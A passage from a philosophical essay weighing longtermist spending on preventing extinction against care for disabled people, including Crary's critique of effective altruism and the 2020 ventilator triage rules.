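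Longtermists could also limit the share of resources that goes to preventing extinction. Rich countries spend a little under 2% of national income on long-term care. If a country spent another 0.1% of national income on preventing extinction and took it all from the care budget, spending on care would fall by about a twentieth, and some people would suffer badly. If it raised the money through general taxes, most people would hardly notice. So the harm to disabled people depends as much on where the money comes from as on how much the government spends.

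The sum alone can't justify such a limit. Someone who relies only on it should keep moving money from care to preventing extinction as long as the next project adds more to the sum than the next carer would. She needs a separate reason to stop, such as a duty to people alive now, or a rule like Shulman and Thornley's that a democratic government should spend no more than its own citizens' interests can justify.

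The third reply is that the two aims often coincide. Better masks, faster vaccines and cleaner air in care homes would help against both an engineered virus and next winter's flu. Disabled people died at much higher rates than others in the last pandemic, so they would gain more than most. The overlap is large for pandemics but small for a lunar colony or a bunker for a thousand people. It also depends on design, since a mask that hides the speaker's lips makes life harder for a deaf patient who lip-reads.

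### Crary's objection

Crary thinks additions like these don't solve the real problem. She accuses longtermists of offering "frighteningly few safeguards" on their moral calculations, but she also says longtermism would be a bad guide to the future even if it stopped stressing extinction. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and time, and her reasons come from her earlier essay on that movement, *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021).

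She mainly argues against the idea that we can judge what is best by looking at everyone's welfare from a detached point of view. She thinks we can't understand an injustice that way, because we need to know its history and listen to those who suffer from it. In the case of the woman in a wheelchair outside the library with six steps, an analyst who compares welfare would note that a ramp would make her somewhat better off, but might find that the money does more good elsewhere. A disabled activist would say that the town built its library for other people and still owes the woman a way in. If the activist is right, the analyst has misunderstood what is wrong, not just undervalued the ramp.

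Crary is equally sceptical about inclusion. She lists critical disability studies among the traditions that effective altruism can't accommodate, because effective altruists ask everyone to state their concerns in terms of doing the most good. If she is right, Wells-Jensen and Beard's proposal to recruit more disabled researchers won't change much unless those researchers are free to question how the field decides what matters.

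Whether a safeguard changes a longtermist's outlook depends on his reason for it. If he protects the care budget because cutting it would look bad and put off donors, Crary is right that his outlook is unchanged, since he would cut it if nobody would notice. But if he protects it because disabled people have a claim that the number of future people can't outweigh, his outlook has changed, even if he still calls himself a longtermist, because he no longer believes that the best total decides what is right.

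Crary's own view is less helpful when there isn't enough for everyone. She accepts that acting rightly often means trying to improve people's welfare, and sometimes means giving people what they are owed instead. But two patients can both be owed the last ventilator. In 2020 the regulators dealt with this by letting doctors compare patients' chances of survival and forbidding them to compare the worth of patients' lives. The regulators still counted how many people a hospital could save, and also listened to disabled people about which comparisons were unjust.
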